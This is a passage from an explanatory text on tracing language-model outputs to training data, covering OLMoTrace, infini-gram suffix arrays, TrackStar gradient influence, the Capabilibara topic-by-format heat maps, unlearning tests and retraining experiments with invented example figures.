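The comparison also depends on which answer the developer starts from. If the model names directed-energy weapons in 60 of 100 answers and dry weather in 15, the remaining 25 may include other causes worth comparing separately. If it names the weapons in only one of 100 answers, the developer is investigating a rare mistake, and a document that explains it may have little effect on what users normally see.

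Users can't see this problem on the screen because the two columns look the same whether the model wrote the left-hand text once or a hundred times.

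## Finding verbatim matches in the whole training corpus

LLM Attributor ranks only fine-tuning documents, so it can't show whether a phrase comes from the pretraining data. OLMoTrace searches the data from every stage of training, but its task is simpler. It finds the parts of a response that appear word for word in that data. Ai2 (the Allen Institute for AI), a nonprofit that publishes its training data along with its models, released the tool in April 2025.

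For a model called OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, OLMoTrace searches 3.2 billion documents with a total of 4.6 trillion tokens:

| Stage of training | Documents | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 3,081 million | 4,575 billion |
| Mid-training (harder material such as math) | 81 million | 34 billion |
| Post-training (following instructions and holding conversations) | 1.7 million | 1.6 billion |

### Which models it covers

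OLMoTrace first supported OLMo 2 32B Instruct, OLMo 2 13B Instruct and OLMoE 1B 7B Instruct (Ai2, *Going beyond open data*, 2025). In November 2025, Ai2 extended it to Olmo 3-Think (32B), which has a new pretraining mix of 5.9 trillion tokens, and changed the spelling to OlmoTrace (Ai2, *Olmo 3*, 2025). A month later, Ai2 added two Olmo 3.1 models to its Playground, the website where people can try its models, but the announcement doesn't mention whether tracing works for them.

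Ai2 is still changing the Playground, and announced in its August newsletter that it had added a model for reading documents (Ai2, 2026). The simplest way to check whether OLMoTrace covers a model is to look for the "Show OlmoTrace" button below one of its responses.

The core code is open source, so anyone who has another model's full training data can build an index for it.

### From a response to a list of documents

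*OLMoTrace* describes five steps:

1. The tool splits the response into tokens and finds every span (a stretch of consecutive tokens) that appears in the training data. A span can't begin or end partway through a word, and it can contain a period or line break only at its end. The tool drops spans that lie inside longer ones.
2. It keeps the least probable spans. Their number is 5 percent of the number of tokens in the response, rounded up, so a response of 458 tokens gets at most 23.
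3. It retrieves up to ten passages for each span. If the span appears more often than that, the tool picks ten passages at random.
4. It merges overlapping spans into one highlight, and passages from the same document into one entry.
5. It ranks the documents with BM25, a standard formula for scoring how well a document matches a search query.

In step 2, the tool estimates a span's probability by multiplying the frequencies of its tokens in the training data. If four common tokens each make up 1 percent of the data, a span of all four has a probability of one in 100 million. A span of two rare tokens that each make up one in a million has a probability of one in a trillion, so the tool selects the shorter span over the longer one. An earlier version kept the longest spans instead, and the documents it found were less relevant.

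Because step 4 merges matches, a highlighted sentence may not appear in any single document. For example, if one document contains "the fire began near the school" and another contains "near the school on Monday", the tool can highlight "the fire began near the school on Monday", although neither document gives the day of the fire.

BM25 resembles the TF-IDF weights in LLM Attributor's Main View. It adds up a score for each word in the query, and rare words count more. With commonly used settings, a word that appears f times in a document scores

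score = rarity × 2.5f / (f + 1.5 × (0.25 + 0.75 × document length / average length))

In a document of average length, ten mentions of a word count only about 2.2 times as much as one. A single mention in a document three times that length counts about half as much as a single mention in an average-length one.

OLMoTrace ranks the retrieved documents using the user's prompt and the whole response as the query, and its formula measures how rare a word is only among those documents. The ranking therefore favors documents on the same subject as the conversation, and a document near the top may have little to do with the claim in the highlighted span.

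### Why one search finds the longest match

A response of 458 tokens contains about 105,000 possible spans, and scanning trillions of tokens for each would take far too long. OLMoTrace instead uses infini-gram, a search engine that Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) described in *Infini-gram*. The search engine relies on a suffix array, which lists every position in a text, sorted by the words that follow.

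Suppose the whole training corpus is "the dry wind fed the dry grass". Sorting its seven positions alphabetically gives this list:

| Place in the list | Position in the corpus | Text from there to the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | dry grass |
| 2 | 2 | dry wind fed the dry grass |
| 3 | 4 | fed the dry grass |
| 4 | 7 | grass |
| 5 | 5 | the dry grass |
| 6 | 1 | the dry wind fed the dry grass |
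| 7 | 3 | wind fed the dry grass |

The suffix array is the middle column: 6, 2, 4, 7, 5, 1, 3. The computer can look up the text at each position in the corpus, so it doesn't need to store the right-hand column.

Suppose a model writes "the dry wind died". Alphabetically, this text belongs between places 5 and 6. It shares its first two words with the entry above and its first three with the entry below, so the longest match is "the dry wind". No other entry can share more, because texts that begin the same way are next to each other in a sorted list. The program needs only one search to find the place and a comparison with the two neighbors, whereas a simpler program would search for "the", then "the dry", and so on until it found nothing.

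The tool repeats this search from every token in the response. Starting from "dry" gives "dry wind", and starting from "wind" gives "wind". Both end where "the dry wind" ends, so the tool discards them as parts of a longer match.

Each step of a search halves the remaining list, so searching trillions of entries takes only about 40 steps. Each step requires two reads from disk, and OLMoTrace splits its index into 12 parts, so each token requires 960 reads. At 80,000 reads per second, the search for a 100-token response takes about 1.2 seconds and needs no graphics processor.

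The index takes 7 bytes per token, 2 for the token and 5 for its entry in the suffix array. That comes to about 32 terabytes for 4.6 trillion tokens, but only 70 megabytes for a fine-tuning set of 10 million tokens. Liu, Min and colleagues released a Python package for building such indexes, so a developer could search a fine-tuning set for exact matches alongside the gradient scores from LLM Attributor.

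### Reading the display

A few seconds after the user clicks the button, highlights appear in the response and a panel of training documents opens beside it. The strongest colors mark the highlights with the most relevant documents. A colored bar on each document shows high, medium or low relevance.

Clicking a highlight limits the panel to documents that contain it. Clicking "Locate span" on a document leaves only the highlights that appear in that document. The user can start with a suspicious phrase, find a document that contains it, and then see how much else the document shares with the response.

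Each entry shows a snippet of about 80 tokens. "View Document" opens a 500-token passage and, for most pretraining documents, gives the URL of the original web page. The longer passage is useful because a snippet can leave out how the document uses the words. For example, a fact-check's quotation of the claim about directed-energy weapons matches exactly even if the fact-check rejects the claim two paragraphs later.

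### How fast and how relevant the results are

*OLMoTrace* tested the tool's speed on 98 conversations from Ai2 staff's use of the models, with responses averaging 458 tokens. Finding the spans and retrieving the passages took 4.46 seconds on average. This time excludes merging and ranking, but both involve far fewer documents.

A human expert then rated the top five documents for each conversation from 0 (a different topic) to 3 (a direct match for what the user probably wanted). For a question about breast cancer symptoms, a passage about heart attack symptoms would get 0. The top-ranked document averaged 1.90, and the top five averaged 1.43.

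GPT-4o gave the same documents somewhat lower scores, 1.73 and 1.28, but broadly agreed with the expert about which were more relevant. Ai2 used GPT-4o to judge several changes to the tool, such as ranking documents by 500 tokens of context instead of 100. The final version scored 1.82 for the first document and 1.50 for the top five.

The improvement came almost entirely from the documents ranked below the first. If a score of 2 or 3 counts as relevant, the share of relevant documents in the top five rose from 47.0 to 55.1 percent. For the first document, the share rose only from 62.2 to 63.3 percent, a difference of one conversation out of 98. The first document still wasn't relevant in more than a third of conversations.

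No person rated the final version. Ai2 appears to have tuned and tested on the same 98 conversations, so the improvement may be smaller on new ones. The ratings measure only whether a document is on the right topic, so a document could score 3 without having affected the response.

### Facts, phrases and calculations

Ai2 suggests three uses for the tool, the first of which is checking facts. When a model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, OLMoTrace found the same words in ten documents. Ai2 advises users to check that such documents come from trustworthy sources before relying on them.

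The number of documents isn't evidence in itself that a claim is true. The tool retrieves at most ten documents for a span, so a popular myth would also get ten, and all ten could be copies of one article. The web address is useful because it lets the user judge the source or look for a better one. As with Louis's definition of an IPO, a match alone doesn't independently confirm the claim.

A match may also cover only part of a claim. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists matching spans from a response about the singer Celine Dion. One ends with "when she won the 1988" and the next begins with "Eurovision Song Contest". She did win that contest, but the two matches alone don't establish it. If the model had written "Academy Award" instead, both spans could still have matched. The user should look for one document that contains the whole claim.

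The second use is finding where "creative" expressions come from. In a Tolkien-style story, the model wrote "I'm going on an adventure", which OLMoTrace matched to a piece of fan fiction about hobbits. The match is good evidence that the model didn't invent the phrase, but weak evidence that it learned it from the fan fiction, because the line is famous from the film of *The Hobbit* and probably appears in many other documents.

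Human writers borrow phrases too, so it is hard to judge from one response whether a model reuses an unusual amount of text, and a comparison group helps. Ai2 reports that Chakrabarty's research group used infini-gram and Google Books to compare bestselling self-published books on Amazon, 200 with a substantial amount of detected AI text and 200 without. The share of rare expressions from earlier books was 4.4 percentage points higher in the first group. The gap with award-winning or nominated literature was 22.5 points, but those books differ from self-published bestsellers in many other ways.

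The third use is tracing mathematical ability. While solving a problem from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, the model correctly calculated that there are 210 ways to choose 4 items from 10. The full calculation appears several times in its training data, and Ai2 concludes that the model "could have easily learned it through memorization".

The model may have memorized the answer, but it may also have learned the general method. To find out, a user could ask for calculations that aren't in the data, perhaps the number of ways to choose 6 items from 17 (12,376). If the model does equally well on many such questions, memorizing individual answers can't explain the ability. The match also covers just one step, and the model still had to work out that this was the right calculation.

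In Ai2's most convincing example, which is unrelated to these three uses, an output from its 13-billion-parameter model gave the model's knowledge cutoff as August 2023, although the pretraining data ended in December 2022. OLMoTrace found the wording in post-training examples where an assistant's reply gives August 2023 as the date of its last update. Ai2 then removed text with such dates from the post-training data for the 32-billion-parameter model.

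The matching examples are a likely cause of the error because the phrase is specific, the date is wrong for this model, and the examples come from the stage that teaches a model how to answer. Ai2 doesn't report whether the new model stopped giving the wrong date, which would have been a useful check.

### Common phrases

*OLMoTrace* warns that users shouldn't treat a matching document as a cause of the response or as support for it. A match can at most corroborate the response, and often doesn't do so. The tool searches for shared wording on the assumption that documents with the same wording are likely to have been influential, but Ai2 didn't test this. Ai2 was less careful when it announced Olmo 3, claiming that users can see "not only what the model is doing, but why".

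Willison (2025), in *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM*, got much less useful results from OLMoTrace. He is a software developer, and he asked Olmo 3-Think for a short biography of himself. The model wrongly said that he had co-founded the AI company Cohere and worked at Anthropic. None of the documents he saw in OLMoTrace had anything to do with him. For example, the phrase "is a software engineer and entrepreneur based in" matched a document about someone else.

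The filter in step 2 may partly explain this. It favors rare tokens, but because it multiplies token frequencies, a long stock phrase can look less probable than a rare name. Eight words that each make up one in a thousand tokens have a product of 10⁻²⁴, whereas three that each make up one in a million have a product of 10⁻¹⁸. The calculation ignores that "software", "engineer" and "entrepreneur" often appear together.

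Short matches are also common in text that nobody copied. Liu, Min and colleagues compared human-written documents with a corpus of 360 billion tokens, after removing corpus documents that overlapped heavily with the human-written ones. At a typical point in the text, the previous six tokens appeared verbatim somewhere in the corpus. OLMoTrace searches about 13 times as many tokens, so matches longer than six tokens may also be coincidental.

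A user can get a rough baseline for the number of highlights by writing a new paragraph on the same subject, asking the model to repeat it, and running OLMoTrace on the result. If this paragraph gets about as many highlights as the model's own text, the highlights in the model's text are probably ordinary phrases.

### Sources that the search misses

The panel in Willison's example also failed to show documents about him that were almost certainly in the training data, since the model knew about Datasette, his real software project.

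A model can learn a fact from one sentence and express it in different words. If it was trained on "the Space Needle opened for Seattle's 1962 exposition" and generated "the tower dates from the 1962 World's Fair", a verbatim search might match only a few words or none. Similarity search has an advantage in such cases.

Small changes cause the same problem in code. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. Each new name interrupts a match, leaving short fragments that many programs share. OLMoTrace did well on pieces of 7 tokens, which rarely contained a renamed variable. On pieces longer than 15 tokens, it scored 29.7 to 45.3 percentage points lower than a method called HST on a measure of how high the true source ranked. The experiments were preliminary, but renamed variables would interrupt matches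 in any exact search.

The display can omit even exact copies. If a phrase appears in 1,000 documents, each has a 1 percent chance of being among the ten the tool picks. Step 2 also discards most of the matches, so a sentence that isn't highlighted could still be a copy.

### Private and copyrighted text

*OLMoTrace* acknowledges that the tool could make personal information, copyrighted text and toxic content in the training data easier to find. Ai2's data was already public, but few people would download trillions of tokens to find someone's phone number. With OLMoTrace, someone could ask the model to repeat a name and address, then open the matching documents. Deleting the original web page doesn't remove its text from the index.

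Infini-gram also has a public search page and a programming interface that cover several open corpora, including the Pile. Quartz's *The pipeline that fed creative work into AI systems* reports that one part of the Pile, Books3, contained about 191,000 copyrighted books from a pirate website. An anti-piracy group forced Books3 offline in July 2023, but copies had already spread. A search tool can help authors find out whether a corpus contains their books, but it also makes passages from those books easier for others to find.

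A book's presence in the training data doesn't mean a model has memorized it. In *How much do open-weight LLMs memorize specific books?*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) tested 200 books from Books3 and found that the extent of memorization varied greatly between models and between books. In extreme cases, a model had memorized an entire book.

The difference could matter in court. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, count more than one hundred pending lawsuits that accuse generative AI of copyright infringement. They expect courts to find that a model contains a copy of a work only if it is straightforward to get the work out of it. (Lemley has represented AI companies in some of these cases.)

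Researchers commonly test for memorization by giving a model 50 tokens from a document and checking whether it continues with the next 50 exactly. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) note in *How much more extraction risk do we find when we count near-verbatim cases?* that 50 tokens is the usual minimum length in the field. They also found that exact tests miss a significant amount of memorized text that the model reproduces with small changes.

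A typical OLMoTrace match is much weaker evidence of copying. Spans can't continue past a period, so a copied paragraph usually appears as separate highlights, one for each sentence. The user can click "Locate span" on one of the documents to see whether it contains all of the highlighted spans.

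## Viewing influence across pretraining data

A verbatim match shows that a pretraining document contains a phrase, but estimating whether the document affected the model's answer requires a gradient for that document and for every other document it is compared with. LLM Attributor computes these gradients when a developer first asks for an attribution, which is practical for a few thousand fine-tuning documents. For pretraining data, researchers compute the influence scores in advance and publish them for others to browse.

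Chang and colleagues applied their TrackStar method to a model with 8 billion parameters and its whole pretraining corpus, English C4, which contains 365 million passages of web text and about 160 billion tokens. At 116 passages per second, the speed dattri-LLM reached with a 3-billion-parameter model, computing gradients for all these passages would take 36 days, and a larger model would take longer.

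Storage is also a problem. A full gradient for 8 billion parameters takes up 32 gigabytes at 4 bytes per number, so saving one for each passage would take nearly 12 million terabytes. Chang and colleagues shorten each gradient to 65,536 numbers, but the index still takes up 87 terabytes. Reading it once from a disk at 3 gigabytes per second would take about eight hours.

One pass through the index can score passages for thousands of prompts at once, so it makes sense to choose the prompts first, save the highest-scoring passages for each, and put only those in a viewer.

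### What TrackStar does to each gradient

TrackStar processes the gradients of the training passages and the query text in the same four steps:

1. Optimizer correction: Some parameters have large gradients on almost any text and would dominate the score. TrackStar divides each entry in the gradient by its typical size, which the training algorithm has already estimated.
2. Projection: A random matrix shortens the gradient enough for TrackStar to save it and reuse it for later prompts.
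3. Curvature approximation: TrackStar shrinks the gradient in directions that are common among the pretraining passages or the test prompts. Many test prompts share a phrase such as "is located in the following country:", and without this step, passages that resemble the phrase tend to rank high for all of them.
4. Normalization: TrackStar scales the result to length 1, as GradCos does, so that long, irrelevant passages with large gradients don't dominate.

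If g is a gradient, V holds the average squares of its entries, P is the projection and R is the curvature matrix, the first three steps give

G = R^(−1/2) P (g / √V)

The score is the cosine similarity between G for the passage and G for the query text. Each G includes half of the curvature correction, so their product contains R⁻¹, much like the influence formula.

Normalization improves the method's results the most. Chang and colleagues tested the method on 5,415 facts, such as the country where Carleton College is located. Without normalization or the curvature step, a passage that stated the fact appeared in the top ten for 1.5 percent of facts. Normalization raised this to 39.3 percent, and the curvature step raised it to 51.5 percent.

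A method can also fail on a large corpus after doing well in a small test. Chang and colleagues evaluated TRAK with a measure that is 1 if a correct sentence always ranks first and 0.5 if it always ranks second. TRAK scored 0.401 when it searched 300 candidate sentences for each fact, but only 0.001 when it searched all 19.6 million sentences in the collection. Developers who test a method on a few hundred documents should therefore be cautious about using it on millions.

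### Stating a fact or changing a prediction

Chang and colleagues used two tests to compare TrackStar with BM25, the word-matching formula that OLMoTrace uses for ranking, and Gecko, an embedding model. In the first, they used a separate language model to check whether the retrieved passages stated the fact. In the second, they trained the finished 8-billion-parameter model for one more step on a single retrieved passage and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose, then averaged the results of doing this for each of the top ten passages.

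| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83 points |
| Gecko | 82.6% | 0.54 points |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11 points |

BM25 found a supporting passage for far more facts, but TrackStar's passages raised the probability about two and a half times as much. The first test measures corroboration and the second estimates contribution. (Chang and colleagues call these "attribution" and "influence", so "attribution" has a narrower meaning in their paper than elsewhere.)

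Poorly chosen statements of the facts don't explain BM25's weaker result in the second test. In a separate test, Chang and colleagues trained the model on Wikipedia sentences already labeled as stating the fact, and the probability rose by 0.52 points. TrackStar's sentences raised it by 0.90 points. A manual check of the judge in the first test found a false positive rate of 13 percent and a false negative rate of 11 percent, but these errors seem too small to explain a gap of 33 points.

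The second test favors gradient methods. TrackStar looks for passages whose gradients in the finished model point the same way as the answer's gradient, and the test takes a training step from that model. The result is good evidence that TrackStar's approximations work, but it isn't evidence that a passage had a large effect when the model originally trained on it, which could have been thousands of steps earlier.

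A word search is the better first step for checking whether the corpus contains a claim, and it needs far less computation than TrackStar. TrackStar is more useful for finding passages that could make the model more likely to repeat the claim.

#### Larger models and longer training

Chang and colleagues also trained models with 154 million and 1 billion parameters on the same corpus. TrackStar's highest-ranked passages were more likely to state the fact for larger models and later in training. Chang and colleagues suggest that more capable models rely more on passages that state a fact. Another possibility is that gradients from weaker models are noisier, which makes the right passages harder to find with TrackStar.

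The gap narrowed but did not close. TrackStar's sentences from Wikipedia had more effect on the largest model than the labeled ones did. That model answered only 32.4 percent of a larger set of factual prompts correctly, so the gap could be quite different in a model that answers many more of them correctly.

TrackStar's limits may also account for some of it. For the two smaller models, the results had almost stopped improving when the shortened gradients reached 65,536 numbers. For the 8-billion-parameter model, they were still improving at that length, but longer gradients would have needed an even larger index.

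### Browsing TrackStar's results

The public viewer shows influential passages for the 8-billion-parameter model on prompts that cover factual questions, commonsense reasoning, arithmetic and open-ended text. The prompts come from a fixed set that Chang and colleagues released with the model's outputs. To investigate a new prompt, a user would need the model and the index, and would have to score the whole corpus again.

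For facts that appeared 100 to 1,000 times in the corpus, close to 40 percent of the top passages stated the fact. About another 40 percent matched at least part of one of the two names in the fact. These results will confuse a user who expects every passage to state the answer.

Some partial matches make sense as the basis for a guess. For the prompt "Alemayehu Shumye died in the city of", the model correctly answered "Addis Ababa". The top passage was about a different man named Alemayehu, a political scientist in California. Chang and colleagues suggest that when a model hasn't learned about a person, it may rely on associations between names and nationalities. Another passage said a man was born in Amsterdam, which helped explain why the model gave Dutch as his native language.

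Other passages are probably noise. The top result for the city where Cadillac was formed was an announcement for a podcast about comics and films. When the model wrongly gave "English" as the language of *Présent*, one of the top results repeated "Sorry, this entry is only available in" many times, followed by lists of languages. TrackStar adds up the gradient over a whole passage, so repeating a slightly relevant phrase can produce a high score.

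Passages that state very common facts can rank below unrelated ones, because the model may have learned those facts early in training, leaving their gradients small by the end.

The viewer can also help explain wrong answers, if the user first checks that the answer is wrong. Chang and colleagues looked up passages for the model's answers to 1,592 questions it had apparently got wrong. In 28.5 percent of cases, at least one of the top ten passages supported the model's answer, often because the answer was a valid alternative. For example, the test's answer for Ricky Gervais's occupation was "comedian," so "actor" was marked wrong. Most of the other passages matched only part of the question or answer, which suggests the model was guessing.

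### From documents to a map

Finding which part of a corpus supports an ability takes more than a ranked list of passages for each prompt. In *Capability Provenance in Language Models* (2026), Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues used TrackStar, run with the Bergson library, to map this for OLMo3-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The study needed an open model because the map is meaningful only if the researchers can confirm that the model trained on the documents, as Ai2 explains in *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack to trace social reasoning* (2026).

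The model's training corpus, Dolma 3, contains about 1.26 billion different documents. Matlin and colleagues used automatic classifiers to sort most of them into 24 topics, such as Literature and Health, and 24 formats, such as News Article and Customer Support. Each of the 576 combinations of topic and format forms a bin. The researchers sampled up to 10,000 documents from each bin, or 5.68 million documents and 10.5 billion tokens in total.

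They then scored these documents against four multiple-choice benchmarks. SocialIQA covers everyday social situations, and ARC-Challenge covers science reasoning. The other two are sets of factual questions from MMLU, one on social sciences and one on science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). For each benchmark, they averaged the gradients over all the questions, each paired with its correct answer. The SocialIQA average covers 10,000 questions, so its map describes the benchmark as a whole and can't explain any particular answer.

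The whole project, including sorting the documents and testing the results, took about 37,000 hours on H200 graphics processors, or more than four years on a single one. The finished map has 576 scores for each of four benchmarks. A developer could easily load all 2,304 scores into a notebook but could not feasibly recompute them there.

#### What averaging gains and hides

Matlin and colleagues found individual document scores too noisy to show which parts of the corpus supported which abilities. Averaging the scores in a bin of documents reduces the noise because random errors partly cancel out. Suppose the scores in a bin have a standard deviation of 1 and a true average of 0.05. One document's score can't reveal such a small effect, but the average of 10,000 scores has a standard error of 1/√10,000 = 0.01, so an effect of 0.05 is easy to detect.

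Averaging works less well in small bins. Seventeen bins had fewer than 10,000 documents, and the smallest, Social Life × Documentation, had only 436. In the same example, the standard error for that bin would be about 0.05, as large as the effect. Averaging also doesn't remove an error that affects every document in a bin the same way, such as a bias toward a certain writing style.

An average hides differences within the bin. If half the documents score +1 and half score −1, the average is zero and the bin looks irrelevant, even though every document in it matters. An average can also hide a single important document, since one score of 100 among 10,000 scores of zero changes it by only 0.01. For the false claim about the Hawaii wildfires, a map like this would probably have missed the post on X.

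The sample also gives most bins equal space, although their true sizes differ widely. In the full corpus, the Literature × Customer Support bin contains about 34,000 documents, while Science & Technology × Academic Writing contains 44 million, about 1,300 times as many. The map compares typical documents from the two bins, but it doesn't show which bin contributed more in total, because a weak average effect in the larger bin could outweigh a strong one in the smaller bin.

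### Reading one cell of the heat map

HCAI-Lab's *Capabilibara* (2026), the public viewer for these results, shows a heat map for each benchmark, with topics along one side and formats along the other. Its Bin Inspector shows one bin at a time. Red cells have positive scores and blue cells negative, but the figures in the first version of the paper use the opposite colors.

The scores are z-scores:

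z = (bin's average − average of all bins) / standard deviation across bins

A score of +2 means the bin is two standard deviations above the average bin for that benchmark. It isn't directly comparable with +2 on another benchmark, whose standard deviation may be different. A slightly negative score doesn't necessarily mean a negative effect, because zero represents the average bin rather than no influence. Matlin and colleagues found that the scores were centered near zero, so this matters mainly for pale cells.

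The most striking cell is Literature × Customer Support, which has these scores:

| Benchmark | z-score |
|---|---|
| SocialIQA | +16.00 |
| ARC-Challenge | −1.92 |
| MMLU STEM | −5.75 |
| MMLU Social Sciences | −7.31 |

The viewer uses the strongest red for every score above +2.5, so the color alone greatly understates the first score. A user has to open the cell to see how unusual it is.

Matlin and colleagues describe the documents in the "Literature" and "Customer Support" bin as short question-and-answer texts from book clubs, with a lot of dialogue and an average length of 245 words. The labels alone suggest help pages for an online bookstore. HCAI-Lab links to a page for browsing the sampled documents, which is a better guide to the bin's contents than the labels.

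Comparing benchmarks shows whether a bin's effect is specific to one ability. Literature × Customer Support has a positive score only for SocialIQA, but Industrial × Documentation is one of the two highest-scoring bins for all four benchmarks. Its high SocialIQA score is therefore not evidence that industrial manuals teach social reasoning in particular.

Matlin and colleagues explain that negative scores mean the documents' gradients oppose those of the benchmark, "not that the data is harmful". Ai2 reports that dialogue-rich writing was more influential on both reasoning benchmarks than on the knowledge benchmarks, but a higher score doesn't always mean that the documents helped. In this bin, ARC-Challenge's score is higher than those of the two MMLU sets but still negative.

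The SocialIQA cell shows that, in this sample, gradients from documents in the Literature × Customer Support bin agreed with correct SocialIQA answers far more, on average, than gradients from documents in other bins. This is far from enough evidence to claim that book-club discussions taught OLMo3-7B to understand people.

#### One cell can dominate the map

Matlin and colleagues compared whole maps by correlating their 576 scores. The SocialIQA map correlated with the other three at about 0.2 or less, while those three correlated with one another at 0.76 to 0.86. They conclude that social reasoning draws on different parts of the corpus, and that this difference doesn't depend on one bin.

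The published scores suggest that one bin, Literature × Customer Support, accounts for about 44 percent of the variation in the SocialIQA map. The squares of the map's 576 z-scores add up to 576, and this bin contributes 16², or 256. Removing it would raise the map's correlation with MMLU Social Sciences from 0.06 to roughly 0.37, and its correlations with the other two benchmarks to about the same level.

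SocialIQA would still stand out from the others, so the main conclusion would hold. But the difference would be much smaller, and less of it would come from a bin that holds about three of every 100,000 documents in the corpus.

### Making the model forget the documents

Matlin and colleagues tested the scores with unlearning, which means training a finished model further so that it loses what it learned from selected documents. This takes much less computation than pretraining the model again without those documents, but may not have the same effect.

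For each topic and benchmark, one copy of the model unlearned the 200 documents with the highest scores for that benchmark, and another copy unlearned 1,000 random documents from the same topic. Repeating this for 24 topics with three random seeds gave 72 pairs of models per benchmark. The table shows how much more accuracy the first copy lost than the second.

| Benchmark | Median extra loss (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
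|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 1.60 | 1.3 to 2.2 |
| MMLU STEM | 0.20 | −0.03 to 0.55 |
| MMLU Social Sciences | 0.17 | −0.18 to 0.42 |
| ARC-Challenge | −0.26 | −0.43 to −0.09 |

For SocialIQA, forgetting the high-scoring documents did more damage than forgetting random ones, even though there were only a fifth as many. This is good evidence that the scores are informative for that benchmark. The effect on MMLU STEM was weak, and its statistical significance depended on the test. There was no clear effect on MMLU Social Sciences. On ARC-Challenge, forgetting random documents did slightly more damage, so the scores did not identify the documents that mattered most.

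Even the SocialIQA result supports the map less directly than it seems to, because both sets of documents in each pair came from the same topic. The test shows that the scores can separate more important documents from less important ones within a topic, but not that a red topic matters more than a blue one.

A smaller experiment did compare topics, using questions about hints, social blunders and characters' motives from another benchmark, ToMBench. Unlearning documents on Social Life lowered accuracy by 24 percentage points more than a control did, the largest loss for any topic. But Social Life ranked only in the middle by attribution score, and across topics the scores had almost no correlation with the loss of accuracy. A developer using the map to find the most important topic for these questions would therefore have chosen the wrong one.

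The latest version of the paper repeats the study on two other open models, Comma and DCLM-Baseline, each with its own training corpus. Unlearning again caused selective damage, but the maps were different, so a bin that is red for OLMo3-7B may not be red for another model.

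## Testing whether the displayed documents changed the output

Pretraining a model again without a few documents costs too much for almost everyone, so the study of OLMo3-7B relied on unlearning. Fine-tuning again costs far less. With LoRA and a few thousand documents, a developer can often retrain a model many times and test directly whether the documents at the top of a list changed the output.

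### The retraining test

1. Write down the prediction before training anything: which documents will go, which output should become rarer, and how large a change would matter. For an influence function at a single checkpoint, the predicted rise in loss is the sum of the removed documents' scores divided by the number of training documents.
2. Remove the top documents and any close copies of them.
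3. Retrain from the same starting model with several random seeds (numbers that fix the starting values of the LoRA matrices and the order of the data). Use the same seeds to train models on the unchanged data.
4. Train control models without an equal number of random documents on the same topic, with a new random draw for each seed. If the control documents came from any topic, the test might only show that articles about fires matter more for questions about fires than articles about earthquakes do.
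5. Generate many answers from every model with the same prompt and settings, and count how many contain the claim. The person counting should have a written rule for what counts and shouldn't know which model wrote which answer.

In this invented example, a developer removes ten documents, uses five seeds, and collects 200 answers from each of the 15 models. The table shows how many answers contain the false claim.

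| Seed | Unchanged data | Ten random documents removed | Top ten removed | Gap between the last two (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 118 | 112 | 96 | 8 |
| 2 | 124 | 126 | 64 | 31 |
| 3 | 109 | 104 | 60 | 22 |
| 4 | 131 | 119 | 91 | 14 |
| 5 | 121 | 116 | 58 | 29 |
| All | 60.3% | 57.7% | 36.9% | 20.8 |

The gaps have a standard deviation of 9.8 points, so the standard error of their average is 9.8/√5 = 4.4. With five pairs, a 95 percent range extends 2.78 standard errors on either side of the average, from about 9 to 33 points. A developer who tried only seed 1 would have seen a drop of 8 points and might have dismissed the list.

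Pooling the 1,000 answers in each column would give a range of 17 to 25 points, which is too narrow. The 200 answers from one model all depend on the same training run, so they aren't separate tests of the removal. Training more models would narrow the range more than collecting more answers from each one.

The top ten documents clearly mattered more than ten random ones on the same topic. But the model still makes the claim in 37 percent of its answers, so it has other sources, perhaps including its pretraining data. The test also doesn't show which of the ten documents mattered. To find out, the developer could put five of them back and train again.

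### Repairs that remove and add documents

A developer who deletes bad documents and adds good ones needs four kinds of training run to separate the two effects. The percentages here are again invented, and show how often each model makes the false claim:

| | No articles added | Reliable articles added |
|---|---|---|
| Suspect posts kept | 60% | 35% |
| Suspect posts removed | 22% | 4% |

Removing the posts lowers the rate by 38 points without the new articles and by 31 points with them. Adding the articles alone lowers it by 25 points. Making both changes lowers it by 56 points, less than the 63-point sum of their separate effects, because they prevent some of the same false answers. The wildfire repair covered only the first and last of these four cases.

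Each percentage should be an average over several seeds. The 7-point overlap depends on all four averages, so measuring it as precisely as a difference between two averages takes about twice as many seeds. The new articles also make training longer, so another control could add the same number of articles about other disasters.

### The linear datamodeling score

A retraining test checks one list. To evaluate a method more generally, researchers often use the linear datamodeling score, the measure behind the earlier results for proxy models. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, compute it in four steps:

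1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, all of the same size.
2. Train a model on each subset and measure its output on the query text.
3. Predict each model's output from the attribution scores, which usually means adding up the scores of the documents in the subset.
4. Compute the Spearman rank correlation between the predictions and the measurements.

Take a training set of four documents with scores of 0.5 (A), 0.3 (B), 0.1 (C) and −0.2 (D). There are six ways to keep two of them:

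| Documents kept | Total score | Predicted rank | Probability of the phrase after retraining | Measured rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.8 | 1 | 62% | 1 |
| A and C | 0.6 | 2 | 48% | 3 |
| B and C | 0.4 | 3 | 31% | 5 |
| A and D | 0.3 | 4 | 50% | 2 |
| B and D | 0.1 | 5 | 35% | 4 |
| C and D | −0.1 | 6 | 12% | 6 |

The differences in rank are 0, 1, 2, 2, 1 and 0, and their squares add up to 10. For m subsets with no ties, the score is

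1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (m(m² − 1)) = 1 − 60/210 = 0.71

Most of the ranking is right, but document D is too low. D has a lower score than C, but replacing C with D makes the phrase more likely whether the other document is A or B.

The linear datamodeling score doesn't measure the size of the effects, since multiplying every attribution score by 1,000 leaves the ranks unchanged. It also rarely tests the document a developer cares about. If each subset leaves out 1 percent of the data, a particular document is missing from only about one subset in a hundred, so a method can do well overall and be wrong about the document it ranks first. Jiao and colleagues add that the score takes hundreds of training runs, which makes it impractical for large models.

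Even a perfect method can't predict one retrained model exactly. Ilyas and Engstrom split the average squared error into two parts:

average squared error = (prediction − average result)² + variance between training runs

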